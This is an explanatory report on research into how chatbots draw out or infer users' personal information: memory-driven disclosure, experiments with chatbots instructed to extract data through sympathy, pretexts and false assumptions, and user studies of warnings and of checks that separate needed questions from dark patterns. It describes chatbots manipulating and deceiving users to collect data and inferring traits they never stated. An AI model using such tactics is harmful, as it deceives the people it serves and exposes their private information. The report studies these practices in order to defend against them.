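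Web forms also fill in stored details, but those are details the user has already entered. A chatbot can use what a user disclosed earlier to prompt them to disclose something new.

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, studied how this happens in ordinary, helpful conversations. They drew 300 user profiles from US census data, each with 24 characteristics such as age, income and health insurance. A language model played each user in 80 conversations with a support chatbot. In some runs, the chatbot could consult summaries of earlier conversations. This memory made it more helpful, but by the later conversations its records also revealed more about the users.

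With memory on, more than a third of the chatbot's replies mentioned a detail from an earlier conversation, often assuming it still applied rather than asking. The simulated users confirmed the detail or did not object, and the summary of the current conversation then recorded it again, sometimes with new information. When Kaneko and colleagues removed these mentions, later disclosures fell about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message would predict. Each mention therefore seems to make further mentions and disclosures more likely.

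Simulated users may not behave like people, so Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight human participants. They asked the participants not to state any of the characteristics. For every participant, the model inferred more new characteristics when memory was on.

### What users never said

Maya asks a chatbot whether brie is safe to eat and whether she should stop doing sprints before the spring. She has never mentioned a pregnancy, but the chatbot infers one and writes her next training plan for the second trimester.

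A company can infer personal information without persuading people to disclose it. Inference relies on statistical links between what people write and who they are, and on people's tendency, described by the FBI, to underestimate the value of the information they give away. The closest older practices are advertising profiles and the "shadow" profiles in the catalogue by Bösch and colleagues. Conversation gives a company more evidence, because people explain their reasons in their own words and the chatbot can test a guess by mentioning it.

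Even a refusal can be informative. Kaneko and colleagues ran some simulations in which users avoided stating their characteristics. Users without health insurance declined to discuss insurance more often than those who had it. After a refusal, the model's next guess leaned towards "not covered", which made it more accurate for uninsured users and less accurate for insured ones. Someone who tries to keep a fact private may therefore reveal it or have a false one recorded.

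### Other people's secrets

Maya's sister texts that she is leaving her husband and hasn't told him yet. Maya pastes the whole message into a chatbot and asks how to reply.

Maya is trying to be a good sister and may not think of this as a disclosure. The FBI warns that questioners often approach friends, relatives and suppliers, who know useful things but may not realise what they shouldn't share. A chatbot provider can get the same kind of information from such people without approaching them.

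*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined chats that users had agreed to share with researchers. People who wanted help with a message often pasted in private texts and emails word for word, especially about work and money. Software also detected identifying details, such as names, in 48% of translation requests. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, information about family or friends was the second most common kind of personal data, just behind locations.

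The nearest screen pattern is Address Book Leeching, which collects names and phone numbers. Users can tell a chatbot more private things about other people, such as the state of someone's marriage. Joshi and colleagues point out that a company could build a "shadow" address book line by line from what users type. ChatGPT also has a feature for finding friends who use it. If a user connects a chatbot to their contacts or email, one permission can expose everyone who has ever written to them.

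Maya can at least read the privacy settings, but her sister may not know that the chat exists or that her message has left the context in which she shared it.

### Old methods

Salespeople, interviewers and con artists used most of these methods long before chatbots. The table matches each method with the closest technique or warning in the FBI and DCSA material.

| Method in a chatbot | Closest human precedent |
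|---|---|
| Trading confidences | Quid pro quo (FBI and DCSA) |
| Unprompted intimate questions | No close match, since a skilled questioner avoids seeming to pry |
| Small steps | "Macro to Micro" (FBI) |
| Adapting to mood | "Good Listener" (FBI) |
| Corrected guesses | Deliberate false statements (FBI and DCSA) |
| Recalling earlier disclosures | "Assumed Knowledge" (FBI) |
| Inferring unstated traits | Adding up small pieces of information over time (DCSA) |
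| Collecting other people's data | "Target the Outsider" (FBI) |

One could conclude that only the scale, the memory and the low effort per person are new. A spy or fraudster can work on only a few people at a time and must choose targets worth the effort, while a chatbot can ask millions of people about their budgets. The psychology doesn't change, and a confidence trickster's sad story may be just as false as a chatbot's claim to have had a sleepless night.

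One test of this view is whether the old defences still work. The FBI advises people to change the subject, give a vague answer or respond with "Why do you ask?" Changing the subject is easier with a chatbot, because nobody is there to take offence and the user can close the window. Asking why is less useful, because the chatbot may not give the real reason. A vague answer may still add to a record that the provider can search years later.

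People are also less likely to be on their guard with a chatbot than with a stranger who asks too many questions at a conference, because they start the conversation themselves to get help. For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), Chiu and Foote interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, who felt safe confiding in them but remained aware of the company and shared selectively. Even so, the human-like design sometimes led them to reveal more than they intended, and many felt powerless over what the company did with their data. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) reports that users worry more as their chats become more intimate, by which time the company may already hold much of the information they worry about.

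Trading confidences, small steps and corrected guesses are therefore old methods that now take little effort. Facts too trivial for a fraudster to pursue become worth collecting, but users can still protect themselves by not answering. Combining memory with inference is different in kind, because not answering may no longer protect them. The evidence for this comes mostly from simulated users, so it is too early to say how often it happens to real ones.

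Providers can also change a chatbot's instructions, a remedy nobody has against a confidence trickster. Kaneko and colleagues told the chatbot not to state, assume or ask users to confirm personal characteristics unless the users raised them first. Its records then revealed about as much as they did without memory. The chatbot was just as helpful and kept most of the continuity between conversations that memory had provided.

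## How much more do people disclose to a chatbot built to ask?

Kaneko and colleagues found that an instruction can make a chatbot record less about its users. In two experiments published in 2025, researchers instead instructed chatbots to get personal information out of people, and counted what real users disclosed.

### Twelve chatbots and 502 people

Zhan and colleagues ran the larger experiment. They recruited 600 participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They excluded 98 who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout the survey. Nearly all of the remaining 502 had used ChatGPT before.

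The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of 12 chatbots and encouraged them to talk about anything they liked. They told participants only that they wanted to learn about people's experience of using a chatbot. Afterwards they explained the real purpose and let participants withdraw their data.

The 12 chatbots combined three openly available models, two from Meta and one from Mistral, with four strategies:

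- The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation.
- The benefit-first chatbot helped with the user's request and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also helped first, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

The reciprocal chatbot combined several tactics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its sympathy from the effect of its promise to keep things private. The direct chatbot also behaved more like the benefit-first one than planned. In about 54% of cases, it dealt with the user's request before asking for information, without being told to.

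### How they counted disclosures

To count disclosures, Zhan and colleagues used NuExtract, a language model that extracts specified facts from ordinary text. They set it to look for 103 kinds of personal information, from names and ages to credit card numbers. Each participant's score was the number of items the model found in their conversation.

One of the researchers checked the tool by coding 60 conversations by hand, five from each chatbot. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 for NuExtract and 0.32 for Presidio, an older Microsoft tool. A kappa of 0.82 is good enough for comparing groups, which is all the researchers used NuExtract for, but any individual count could still be wrong.

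The score gives every item the same weight, so a home country counts as much as a health condition. People revealed their age, hobbies and country most often, and their health and income less often. The tool also can't distinguish a real name from an invented one.

### More information, but less of it true

The direct and benefit-first chatbots collected the most information, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot collected less than either, but significantly more than the ordinary chatbot, whose scores mostly clustered around zero.

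The researchers compared the groups with a rank-based test, which doesn't show how many times more one group disclosed than another. From their figures, we can calculate the share of the variation in people's ranks associated with each factor by dividing the test statistic by one less than the number of participants. This is about 44% (218.96/501) for the four strategies and about 3% (14.08/501) for the three models. The instructions therefore mattered far more than the model that followed them, although people disclosed more to the largest model than to the two small ones. The largest model tended to ask several questions at once, and people were more likely to think it asked for too much data, but they didn't rate it as a greater privacy risk.

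In their abstract, Zhan and colleagues call the social strategies the most effective, even though the reciprocal chatbot collected less personal information than two of the other chatbots. Their argument for it is based on how honest and comfortable its users were.

| Chatbot | Information obtained | Conversations with signs of discomfort | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least | Not reported | 3 |
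| Reciprocal | More than ordinary | None | 4 |
| Benefit-first | Most | 19% | 17 |
| Direct | Most | 34% | 16 |

To check whether people had been honest about giving the chatbot false information, the researchers took 70 people who said they had and 70 who said they hadn't, and compared what they had typed with their Prolific records. They could check 41 people in the first group, and 40 of them had given false details. Of the 20 they could check in the second group, 17 had told the truth. People's reports of their own honesty were therefore mostly reliable.

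The last column of the table shows how many of the 40 confirmed cases involved each chatbot. These are counts, not rates, and there was less to check for the ordinary chatbot because its users revealed so little. But the survey answers from all 502 people show the same pattern. People reported giving more false and incomplete information to the direct and benefit-first chatbots than to the other two.

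They also found those chatbots' questions less relevant and less justified. One person wanted advice about changing jobs and expected questions about their skills, but the benefit-first chatbot asked for their name and age. The reciprocal chatbot's ratings for trust, relevance and justification didn't differ significantly from the ordinary one's. With roughly 125 people using each strategy, a large difference would probably have shown up, but a smaller one could have been missed.

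A few people found the reciprocal chatbot's stories inauthentic, and one told it, "You don't need it. You're just an AI". Even so, this chatbot may be the most worrying of the four for privacy, because people who find a question reasonable have no reason to answer with an invented name, which would be of little use to a company.

### A form compared with a conversation

Zhan and colleagues also compared their chatbots with a form. They showed 50 people a page that offered a more personalised chat in return for details such as age, income and religion. They labelled the details optional and included a button for continuing without giving them. Only 12 (24%) gave any. With the largest model, 39 of 40 people who used the benefit-first chatbot disclosed something, as did 40 of 43 who used the reciprocal one.

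The answers also differed in content. Only three people answered the form's open question, and one of them wrote "I like country music". A participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice told it that the couple had met at 16 and that their mother still opposed the marriage.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but factors other than the format could have contributed to it. The researchers recruited the form group separately rather than randomly assigning people to a form or a chatbot. They compared the form with the two chatbots that had been most successful at getting people to disclose. The form asked for everything before people had received any help, and they could skip it all with one click, while chatbot users who wanted to avoid every question had to keep ignoring them. The researchers had also excluded people who hardly talked to their chatbot.

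One of their comparisons is also uneven. It compares the share of questions people answered with the two chatbots, 84% and 88%, with the share of people who completed every field of the form, 6%. Three people filled in the whole form, nine filled in part of it and 38 left it blank, so the share of fields completed must lie between 6% and 24%, which is still far below the chatbots' rates.

The form didn't guarantee honesty either. Four of the 12 people who used it gave false details, including all three who completed every field.

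Randomised experiments on websites support the idea that conversation itself increases disclosure. In *Onboarding with a Chat*, Adam and Klumpe (2019) randomly varied what 2,095 visitors to a German start-up's website saw. Visitors were more likely to disclose information when the requests appeared as a conversation instead of a static page. They were also more likely to disclose it when the platform gave some information about itself, and this effect was stronger in the conversational version.

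Adam and Benlian's *From web forms to chatbots* found similar effects on whether people gave their email address, in a field experiment with 386 people and an online experiment with 182. Part of the effect seemed to come from a stronger sense of dealing with someone and from changes in how much people worried about privacy.

Conversation doesn't always produce fuller answers, though. In *Taking the Chat out of Chatbot?*, Sachdeva, Kim and Dennis found that people wrote shorter and poorer product reviews for a chatbot than on a web form. Fuller answers aren't always more accurate, either. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers, Rhim and colleagues found that people disclosed more to survey chatbots with a more conversational style, but were slightly more inclined to give answers that made them look good.

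### Going after one kind of information

The chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial collected any personal information users would give. A fraudster or an advertiser may want something specific, such as a phone number or a salary. Zhang and colleagues, a separate team at Tsinghua University, tested whether a chatbot could seek one chosen kind of information while helping with something else.

The study recruited 84 people in China through posters in WeChat groups. Their average age was just under 24, and most had a background in engineering or mathematics. In November 2024, each person had nine conversations about study, work or daily life on a website that resembled ChatGPT. Depending on the setting, the chatbot sought either a particular kind of information, such as financial or medical details, or personal information of any kind.

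Each setting had seven versions of the chatbot. Four used a single strategy, one switched between strategies at random, and one chose a strategy to suit the user. The seventh, the baseline, had no particular strategy but was still instructed to obtain personal information without appearing intrusive. Because the experiment had no ordinary chatbot for comparison, it shows only what the strategies added to a chatbot already instructed to seek personal information.

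| Approach | Conversations that yielded the targeted kind of information |
|---|---|
| Chosen to suit the user | 73.3% |
| Misleading statements and pretexts | 63.3% |
| Random mix | 56.8% |
| Appeals to what other people do | 53.5% |
| Gradual move from easier subjects | 49.5% |
| Wrong assumptions about the user | 46.2% |
| Baseline | 32.7% |

Success also depended on the kind of information. Chatbots that targeted lifestyle details obtained some in 98% of conversations, but chatbots with a different target also obtained them in more than three-quarters of conversations. Information that people use to prove their identity was harder to get. Chatbots with no particular target never obtained any, whereas those that targeted it succeeded in 44% of conversations. This is the best evidence in the experiment that giving a chatbot a specific goal affects what it obtains.

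Some people had a firm reason to refuse. When the chatbot offered to organise one participant's project files in return for a work login, the participant said company policy forbade sharing it. The chatbot dropped the request and kept helping.

### How far to trust the percentages

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that 61.7% of conversations with a strategy yielded the targeted kind of information, compared with 20.2% without one, an increase of 205%. But they also put the baseline at 32.7%, the figure in the table, and don't explain the difference. The six strategies in the table average 57.1%, about 75% above that baseline. The strategies seem to have helped on either calculation, but it is unclear by how much.

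Another pair of figures is hard to reconcile. Reportedly, appeals to what other people do succeeded in 53.5% of conversations but produced an average of 0.31 targeted items. If both figures are per conversation, the average must be at least 0.535, because every success involves at least one item.

Seven versions in two settings make 14 conditions with about six people in each, so the baseline figure for targeted requests comes from one such group. Disclosure rates varied widely between people, with the lowest only 13% of the highest, so one unusually talkative or guarded person could change a group's result.

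Six people had nine conversations each, 54 in total. If these were independent, a true success rate of 50% could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from 37% to 63%. But the same person's conversations tend to resemble one another. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 54 conversations provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the range widens to roughly 25% to 75%. Every figure in the table falls within that range, so the order of the strategies could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

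Two of the researchers separately hand-coded a fifth of the conversations for disclosures, with good agreement (kappa of 0.85), and one of them coded the rest. To protect participants' anonymity, they didn't check whether the information was true. Participants said afterwards that it was, but Zhan and colleagues found that people often invent details when a chatbot pries, so some of these answers may also have been false.

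Zhang and colleagues also say that the attack works with different models, including a small one. They used three models to assess the user and choose an approach, but GPT-4o wrote every reply that participants saw, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model could have held the same conversations by itself.

People's ratings of the chatbots were also mixed. When the chatbots sought any kind of information, people trusted the adaptive version more than the baseline and were more satisfied with it. When the chatbots targeted specific information, Zhang and colleagues write that the versions differed significantly on every measure, but their statistics show no significant difference in trust or satisfaction.

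The researchers conclude, mainly from favourable ratings and comments, that users failed to notice the manipulation. But people can like a chatbot and still feel pressured by it. One participant said the chatbot's enthusiasm made it hard to refuse.

### Chatbots without instructions to pry

Neither experiment seems to have a published replication, and both used models that are now well out of date. Some newer work is about protection instead. *Disclose with Care* (2026), for example, describes a 188-person experiment that compared privacy controls for a chatbot that conducts interviews.

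The closest recent experiment on disclosure is a five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, though its chatbots gave relationship advice and had no instructions to extract information. The researchers counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts that people shared. The count rose in every group, and faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. From the first day to the last, it rose by an estimated 1.0 disclosures with memory and about 0.6 without personalisation. The topic changed each day, which may explain part of the general rise but not the difference between the groups.

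Overall, people averaged 3.34 disclosures with memory and 3.04 without personalisation, a small difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They didn't report disclosing more, so if the effect is real, they may not have noticed it.

People also reveal a good deal to chatbots without being encouraged to. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that participants disclosed some personal data in 35% of their ChatGPT conversations. The ordinary chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' trial obtained almost none, perhaps because people had only a short chat with an unfamiliar system and no pressing problem to solve. The two studies counted disclosures differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But if the trial underestimates what people normally disclose, it also exaggerates how much more a chatbot built to ask would get in everyday use.

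### From the laboratory to real products

Zhan and colleagues showed that a short set of written instructions can turn a freely available model into a chatbot that gets people to reveal much more about themselves. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues set out to measure how many companies use such instructions. A figure such as 61.7% describes what happened when researchers told a chatbot to pry, not the chance that ChatGPT or a shop's support chatbot will extract the same information.

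The research setting could have raised or lowered disclosure. People may have disclosed more because they trusted a university. But many participants in Zhan and colleagues' trial gave the chatbot false details even though Prolific already had the correct ones, which suggests they were still wary. Each participant also had only one conversation, so the chatbot could not build on earlier ones.

The closest real-world equivalent is probably a custom chatbot that an outsider has built on a large company's model. Zhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's store alone had more than three million of these, and that their creators can write the instructions and connect the chatbot to outside services. Someone could collect personal data this way without training a model or attracting users to an unknown website. Researchers could begin to estimate how many creators do this by testing a random sample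 of the store's chatbots.

The provider of a mainstream chatbot is in the best position to measure how much more people disclose when the chatbot asks them personal questions. With users' consent, it could randomly turn optional personal questions on or off for some of them and count what each group disclosed. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came fairly close to this, but they studied paid volunteers discussing assigned topics, not people using a Google product for their own reasons.

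## Do users notice, and do warnings help?

People have to notice that a chatbot is prying before they can refuse to answer it. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, people disclosed more to the sympathetic chatbot than to the ordinary one, but trusted the two about equally. Shi and colleagues tested recognition more directly by showing people manipulative replies and asking what they thought of them.

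### Eleven pairs of replies

The 34 participants were all aged 18 to 29 and had used a chatbot at least five times in the previous month. The recruitment advertisement didn't mention manipulation. In an interview over Zoom, each participant read 11 short scenarios, one for each type of dark pattern on the researchers' list. Each scenario came with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants said which reply they preferred, whether anything seemed manipulative, how they felt about it and who they thought was responsible.

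On average, participants noticed about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, though one noticed only two and others noticed all 11. Thirty-one people objected when a chatbot recommended particular Amazon products to someone who wanted to sleep better, but only 17 noticed exaggerated praise.

The two privacy types fell somewhere in the middle. An average of 7.5 implies about 255 recognitions in total. Shi and colleagues report 142 of these for six other patterns, which leaves about 113 for the five that include both privacy types, averaging roughly 23 people per pattern.

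In the scenario for unprompted intimacy probing, a user tells an AI character that their day was "just okay". The chatbot asks permission to pose a personal question, then says it likes getting to know people deeply. Many participants found this unsettling, and one said the chatbot was snooping. Another said the question "crossed a line" but didn't consider it manipulative, so people can dislike a personal question without recognising it as a tactic.

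In the behavioral profiling scenario, a user has told ChatGPT about their childhood, a breakup and their mental health over several sessions. When they say they feel unmotivated, the chatbot draws conclusions about them from those conversations. Twenty-nine of the 34 participants recognised this as manipulative, though some probably did so only after the researchers explained it.

The profiling result probably overstates how much people would notice in everyday use. Participants objected because the chatbot revealed how much it remembered. If a company used the same profile to choose an ad or adjust the next answer, users would see no sign of it.

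### Why people noticed some patterns and missed others

People reacted fastest when a chatbot broke an obvious rule, for example by claiming to be a licensed counsellor. They also noticed one-sided content, sales pitches, wasted time and unexpected personal questions. Past experience helped people notice. One participant was alert to intimacy probing because a chatbot had once asked about their boss during a conversation about careers.

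Users missed patterns that resembled ordinary chatbot behaviour. Some read flattery as politeness and long answers as thoroughness, and others were satisfied as long as the response contained the answer they needed. A few doubted their own judgement and assumed the chatbot was right. This is a problem for privacy because people have little reason to object to a question that sounds helpful and relates to the task.

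The study probably made the patterns easier to spot than they would be in real life. The interviewers asked about manipulation, and participants could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral version, which someone using a chatbot never sees. Participants also weren't trying to get anything done or confiding anything of their own. Each pattern had only one scenario, so it is hard to tell whether people recognised the pattern or just reacted to that example. The results may not apply to older people or those who rarely use chatbots.

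### People who didn't mind

People preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases (18%) in which they had recognised the pattern. For profiling, the figure was eight out of 29 people (28%). With so few people, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 46%, so profiling may be no more acceptable than the other patterns. Still, some users apparently like a chatbot that remembers them even when they can see the problem.

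P16, a participant in Shi and colleagues' study, said the intimate question crossed a line and that users could do little about it, but also called it "a fun [twist]" for someone chatting for entertainment. P16 may have been imagining different situations, since a question that suits a companion app could be intrusive in a work tool. If so, asking people whether they accept a pattern in general isn't very informative.

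Participants also disagreed about who was to blame. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 people held the company responsible, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. Six people blamed the user for falling for flattery. One thought that a company's disclaimers put it in a "grey area". Shi and colleagues argue that the organisations behind the chatbot should be responsible. A practical reason to agree is that only the company can change the model's instructions for everyone.

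### What users say they expect

Surveys cover more people, though they measure opinions and remembered behaviour. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47% said they discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 13% legal questions.

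The survey also tested when people find it acceptable for someone else to share their ChatGPT conversations. Each person rated 30 short scenarios in which the researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, for what purpose and whether the user had consented. Only consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details had a detectable effect. People were no more comfortable with chats going to a hospital than to a big technology company, or being used for research than for advertising.

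This is surprising because contextual integrity treats the recipient as central to whether a flow of information is proper. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, whoever receives them. That would still fit the theory, since all the recipients were outside the original conversation.

British users did distinguish between uses of chat data. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people who used chatbots at least monthly (*Hoovered up as a data point*, 2025). About three-quarters were slightly or not at all concerned about companies training models on chats. But 52% were quite or very concerned about a company using someone's questions about an illness to sell targeted ads, and 59% about one using budgeting questions in a way that affected a credit score. The results may differ from the American survey's because these scenarios described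 a harm people could picture, while the American survey only named a purpose.

In one of the British scenarios, which came close to a privacy dark pattern, a chatbot manipulates someone into revealing their bank details. Only 21% of respondents had thought of this before, and 64% considered it possible, the lowest share for any of the ten scenarios. A third were very concerned. People who have never considered that a chatbot might try to get information out of them are unlikely to watch for it.

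### Concern without action

Researchers call it the "privacy paradox" when people say they care about privacy but do little to protect it. A common explanation is that they weigh the risks against the benefits and decide sharing is worthwhile. Others argue that people who seem indifferent are often resigned, and that people would protect themselves if they had usable choices.

Some of the apparent contradiction comes from the questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness has good reason to call their chats sensitive, as a patient would a medical record. In the British survey, 79% were at least slightly willing to tell a chatbot about their health if the task required it. People can want an answer about an illness and still object to an advertiser learning about it.

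Many people also don't know what privacy options they have or what those options do. Malki and colleagues found that only 29% of participants knew they could opt out of training, and 7% had done so. Over a third believed that opting out would also remove what a model had already learned from their data. Almost half expected the model to lose what it had learned from them within days of deleting their chats or account. People who delete a conversation for this reason are trying to protect their privacy, but deletion doesn't have the effect they expect.

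Lack of knowledge only partly explains why people left training on. Sixty-one participants knew about the training opt-out, but only 15 in the whole sample had used it, so at least 46 knew about it and didn't opt out. Many of them may not have minded, since most participants weren't worried about training.

People who do mind often have poor options. One participant worked hard to withhold personal details but then got answers that were "too generic". Another felt that avoiding the app wouldn't help, because "you're still hoovered up as a data point". Only 14 people expressed this kind of cynicism or distrust in their written answers, though not everyone was asked about it directly in the survey.

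A lack of real choices therefore seems to explain better than indifference why worried people do nothing, though other people are content with the trade. If people don't protect themselves because it is difficult or they don't know how, they should do it more when it becomes easy, which we wouldn't expect if they were indifferent.

### A warning before the message goes out

For a small study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface with a panel that appeared when someone tried to send a name, email or postal address, phone number, social security number or date of birth. Users could replace the detail with a label such as "[SSN]", swap it for a fake one or, for addresses and birth dates, make it less specific. The panel also had shortcuts to the memory and training settings. Users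 could ignore the panel and send the message unchanged.

Ten computer science students used the chatbot for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a contract. They didn't know the study was about privacy. In the first session, without the panel, eight showed no sign of considering privacy, and nobody opened the privacy settings. In the second session, with the panel, eight anonymised at least some of the flagged details, and five used one or both of the settings. One student said they wouldn't normally anonymise anything, but the panel made it easy.

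This supports the view that effort and lack of awareness hold people back. But everyone used the panel in the second session, so practice may have contributed to the change. The exercise also supplied the personal details, and some students treated these differently from their own. One admitted to being less careful with other people's information.

The panel also had drawbacks. The students worried that removing details would make the answers less accurate, and the fake names caused confusion because the panel replaced every name with the same one. The panel also gave some students a false sense of security. The researchers had deliberately set it up not to flag other sensitive information, such as bank account numbers and health details. Four students noticed some of this information or realised there might be more, but did nothing to protect it. Only one removed details that the panel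 hadn't flagged.

A warning can also influence what people consider sensitive. One student hadn't thought addresses or birth dates were that important, but decided they must be when the panel flagged them. People could likewise decide that a medical condition isn't sensitive if a tool never flags it.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a second paper on the same ten students, examined whether the lesson lasted. The researchers asked the students what they could do to protect sensitive information in ChatGPT, once before the sessions and again at least a week after them.

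| Protective step | Students who mentioned it before | Students who mentioned it after |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the information out | 10 | 4 |
| Replace it with a label | 2 | 9 |
| Replace it with a fake detail | 1 | 7 |
| Make it less specific | 0 | 2 |
| Opt out of training | 2 | 1 |
| Turn off memory | 0 | 2 |

The students remembered the panel's techniques, but fewer of them mentioned leaving the information out, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to repeat. If the panel did make them think less about withholding information, that would be a drawback, because leaving a question unanswered is the best defence against a chatbot that asks for something it doesn't need.

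Neither paper tested the panel with a chatbot designed to extract data. The students pasted in documents, and the chatbot did what they asked. With a chatbot that sought personal data, the panel could catch a phone number before it was sent, but it would miss much of what people reveal in conversation. Participants in Zhan and colleagues' trial most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country. The panel's list includes none of these, and it doesn't cover a sentence such as "I think my husband is having an affair". The panel also examines only the user's message, so it can't flag a chatbot's question as unnecessary.

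### A warning about the chatbot

*AI Watchdog*, from August 2026, describes a tool that flags a chatbot's manipulative messages as they appear. This could give users a chance to reconsider a question before they answer it. Interviews by Shi and colleagues suggest that some people would benefit. One participant said they wouldn't have noticed the flattery if nobody had pointed it out, and would have been "subtly influenced".

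Manipulative chatbot messages are harder for a warning tool to detect than phone numbers, because the same question can be useful in one conversation and intrusive in another. If manipulation is rare, even a fairly accurate tool will produce many false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 chatbot messages are manipulative, and that the tool catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would give 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so about three in four would be wrong. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave about ten false warnings, and most warnings would then be correct. The automated judges that researchers use to test chatbots can make the same mistakes, but their false alarms waste researchers' time rather than interrupt users.

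People who see too many false warnings may start dismissing them all, just as people became more likely over time to close cookie banners without choosing. The panel study couldn't show whether this happens, because each student used the panel in only one session of at most 80 minutes, though one student was already sending every flagged detail unchanged. The study also didn't measure how often the panel would flag the wrong thing in ordinary use, because the panel was built to recognise details the researchers had planted.

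Researchers could test whether warnings protect people by repeating the disclosure experiments with a warning tool switched on for a random half of the participants. They would need to count what people disclosed over several weeks, both to a chatbot designed to draw out personal information and to an ordinary one. If the tool reduced disclosure equally in both cases, it would be making people more cautious in general, and they would also withhold details that would have improved the chatbot's answers.

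## How can a test tell a dark pattern from a useful question?

The hardest chatbot requests to judge are those a good adviser would also make. Joshi and colleagues classify requests for room dimensions after a question about furniture as Privacy Zuckering, and ChatGPT's offer to interpret lab results as Safety Blackmail. But an adviser needs the room's dimensions to recommend furniture that fits, and needs the lab results to interpret them.

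Joshi and colleagues worry about "consistent and persistent requests", especially from chatbots designed to keep people talking. Their furniture example has only one round of questions, so it doesn't show persistence.

A test that counted every personal question as a fault would also encourage bad design. A chatbot that can't ask may guess the answer or search the user's email for it, and the user may never find out.

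Users' approval doesn't show that a question was necessary either. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The chatbot first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, for example whether they would install the lock themselves. These people felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the advice and accepted more of it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement in their instructions.

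The researchers chose questions whose answers could affect the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to useless ones. If useless questions also make people feel understood, a provider could collect data it doesn't need and see its satisfaction scores rise.

### Four checks

Four checks help to separate a useful request from a dark pattern:

- Does the data improve the answer?
- Is the stated reason for wanting it true?
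- Does the chatbot respect a refusal?
- Would the user expect what the company later does with the data?

Room dimensions pass the first check if the user wants furniture that fits, but a plan of the whole home would be excessive for someone buying one chair. The numbers in a lab report also pass. The user's name and ID number would fail, but ChatGPT advised leaving them out. Neither example includes a refusal, so the third check can't be applied. The fourth depends on the company's practices, which a screenshot of the chat doesn't show.

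Each check identifies a different fault. A question that fails only the first check may be clumsy, but it becomes a dark pattern if the chatbot asks it predictably and the provider benefits. Giving a false reason for a question is deception, and asking again after the user refuses is pressure. If a question fails only the fourth check, it may be fine to ask, but the provider should change how it uses the answer or get proper consent for that use.

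Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) used a comparable method in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*. Their annotators examined how the websites of 100 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, let Californians request their own data. They first asked whether a design violated reasonable expectations of clarity and simplicity, and then identified how it obstructed people. Extra effort alone didn't make a design a dark pattern. An identity check, for instance, may protect people on one site and be an excessive barrier on another. Sun and colleagues hold that a test has to handle such ambiguity, because some borderline cases have no clear answer.

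### The least information that works

The first check is the easiest to measure. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) looks for the least personal information a model needs to answer a message as well as it would with the full message.

Their software first marks the personal details in a message. It can keep each detail, generalise it (turning "New York" into "a city in the U.S.") or replace it with a placeholder. The software sends the most protective version to the model first, and a second model compares the answer with the answer to the original message. If the new answer is worse, the software restores a little information and tries again. The first version that passes contains the minimum information the model needs to give an answer that is no worse.

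A message with five personal details has 3^5, or 243, possible versions. To shorten the search, the software first changes one detail at a time to find any that the model needs, then leaves those unchanged.

The minimum varied greatly between models. On real, open-ended requests, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the personal details, needed only a general version of another 8.6%, and needed the remaining 5.7% in full. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed 69.7% in full. Whether a question is necessary can therefore depend on which model the chatbot uses.

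These figures measure the information the model needs to receive, which can be less than the finished text needs to contain. For example, if a user wants a letter signed with their name, the model can write it with a placeholder, and the software restores the name afterwards. Zhou and colleagues also chose messages in which people had revealed at least three personal details, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary messages.

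Models were poor at predicting which details they could do without, and often generalised a detail that they could have left out completely. A needless question may therefore come from a poor prediction of what the model needs rather than a plan to collect data. For the same reason, testers shouldn't rely on a model's prediction of whether a detail is necessary. They should remove the detail and compare the answers.

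Testers could adapt this method to a chatbot's own questions. When the chatbot asks for a user's salary, they could give an exact figure in one conversation, give a rough range in another, and decline in a third. If the chatbot's final answers are equally good in all three, it didn't need the salary. If only the refusal leads to a worse answer, the chatbot needed no more than the rough range, and asking for an exact figure was asking for too much detail. Because replies vary by chance, the testers would have to repeat each version several times.

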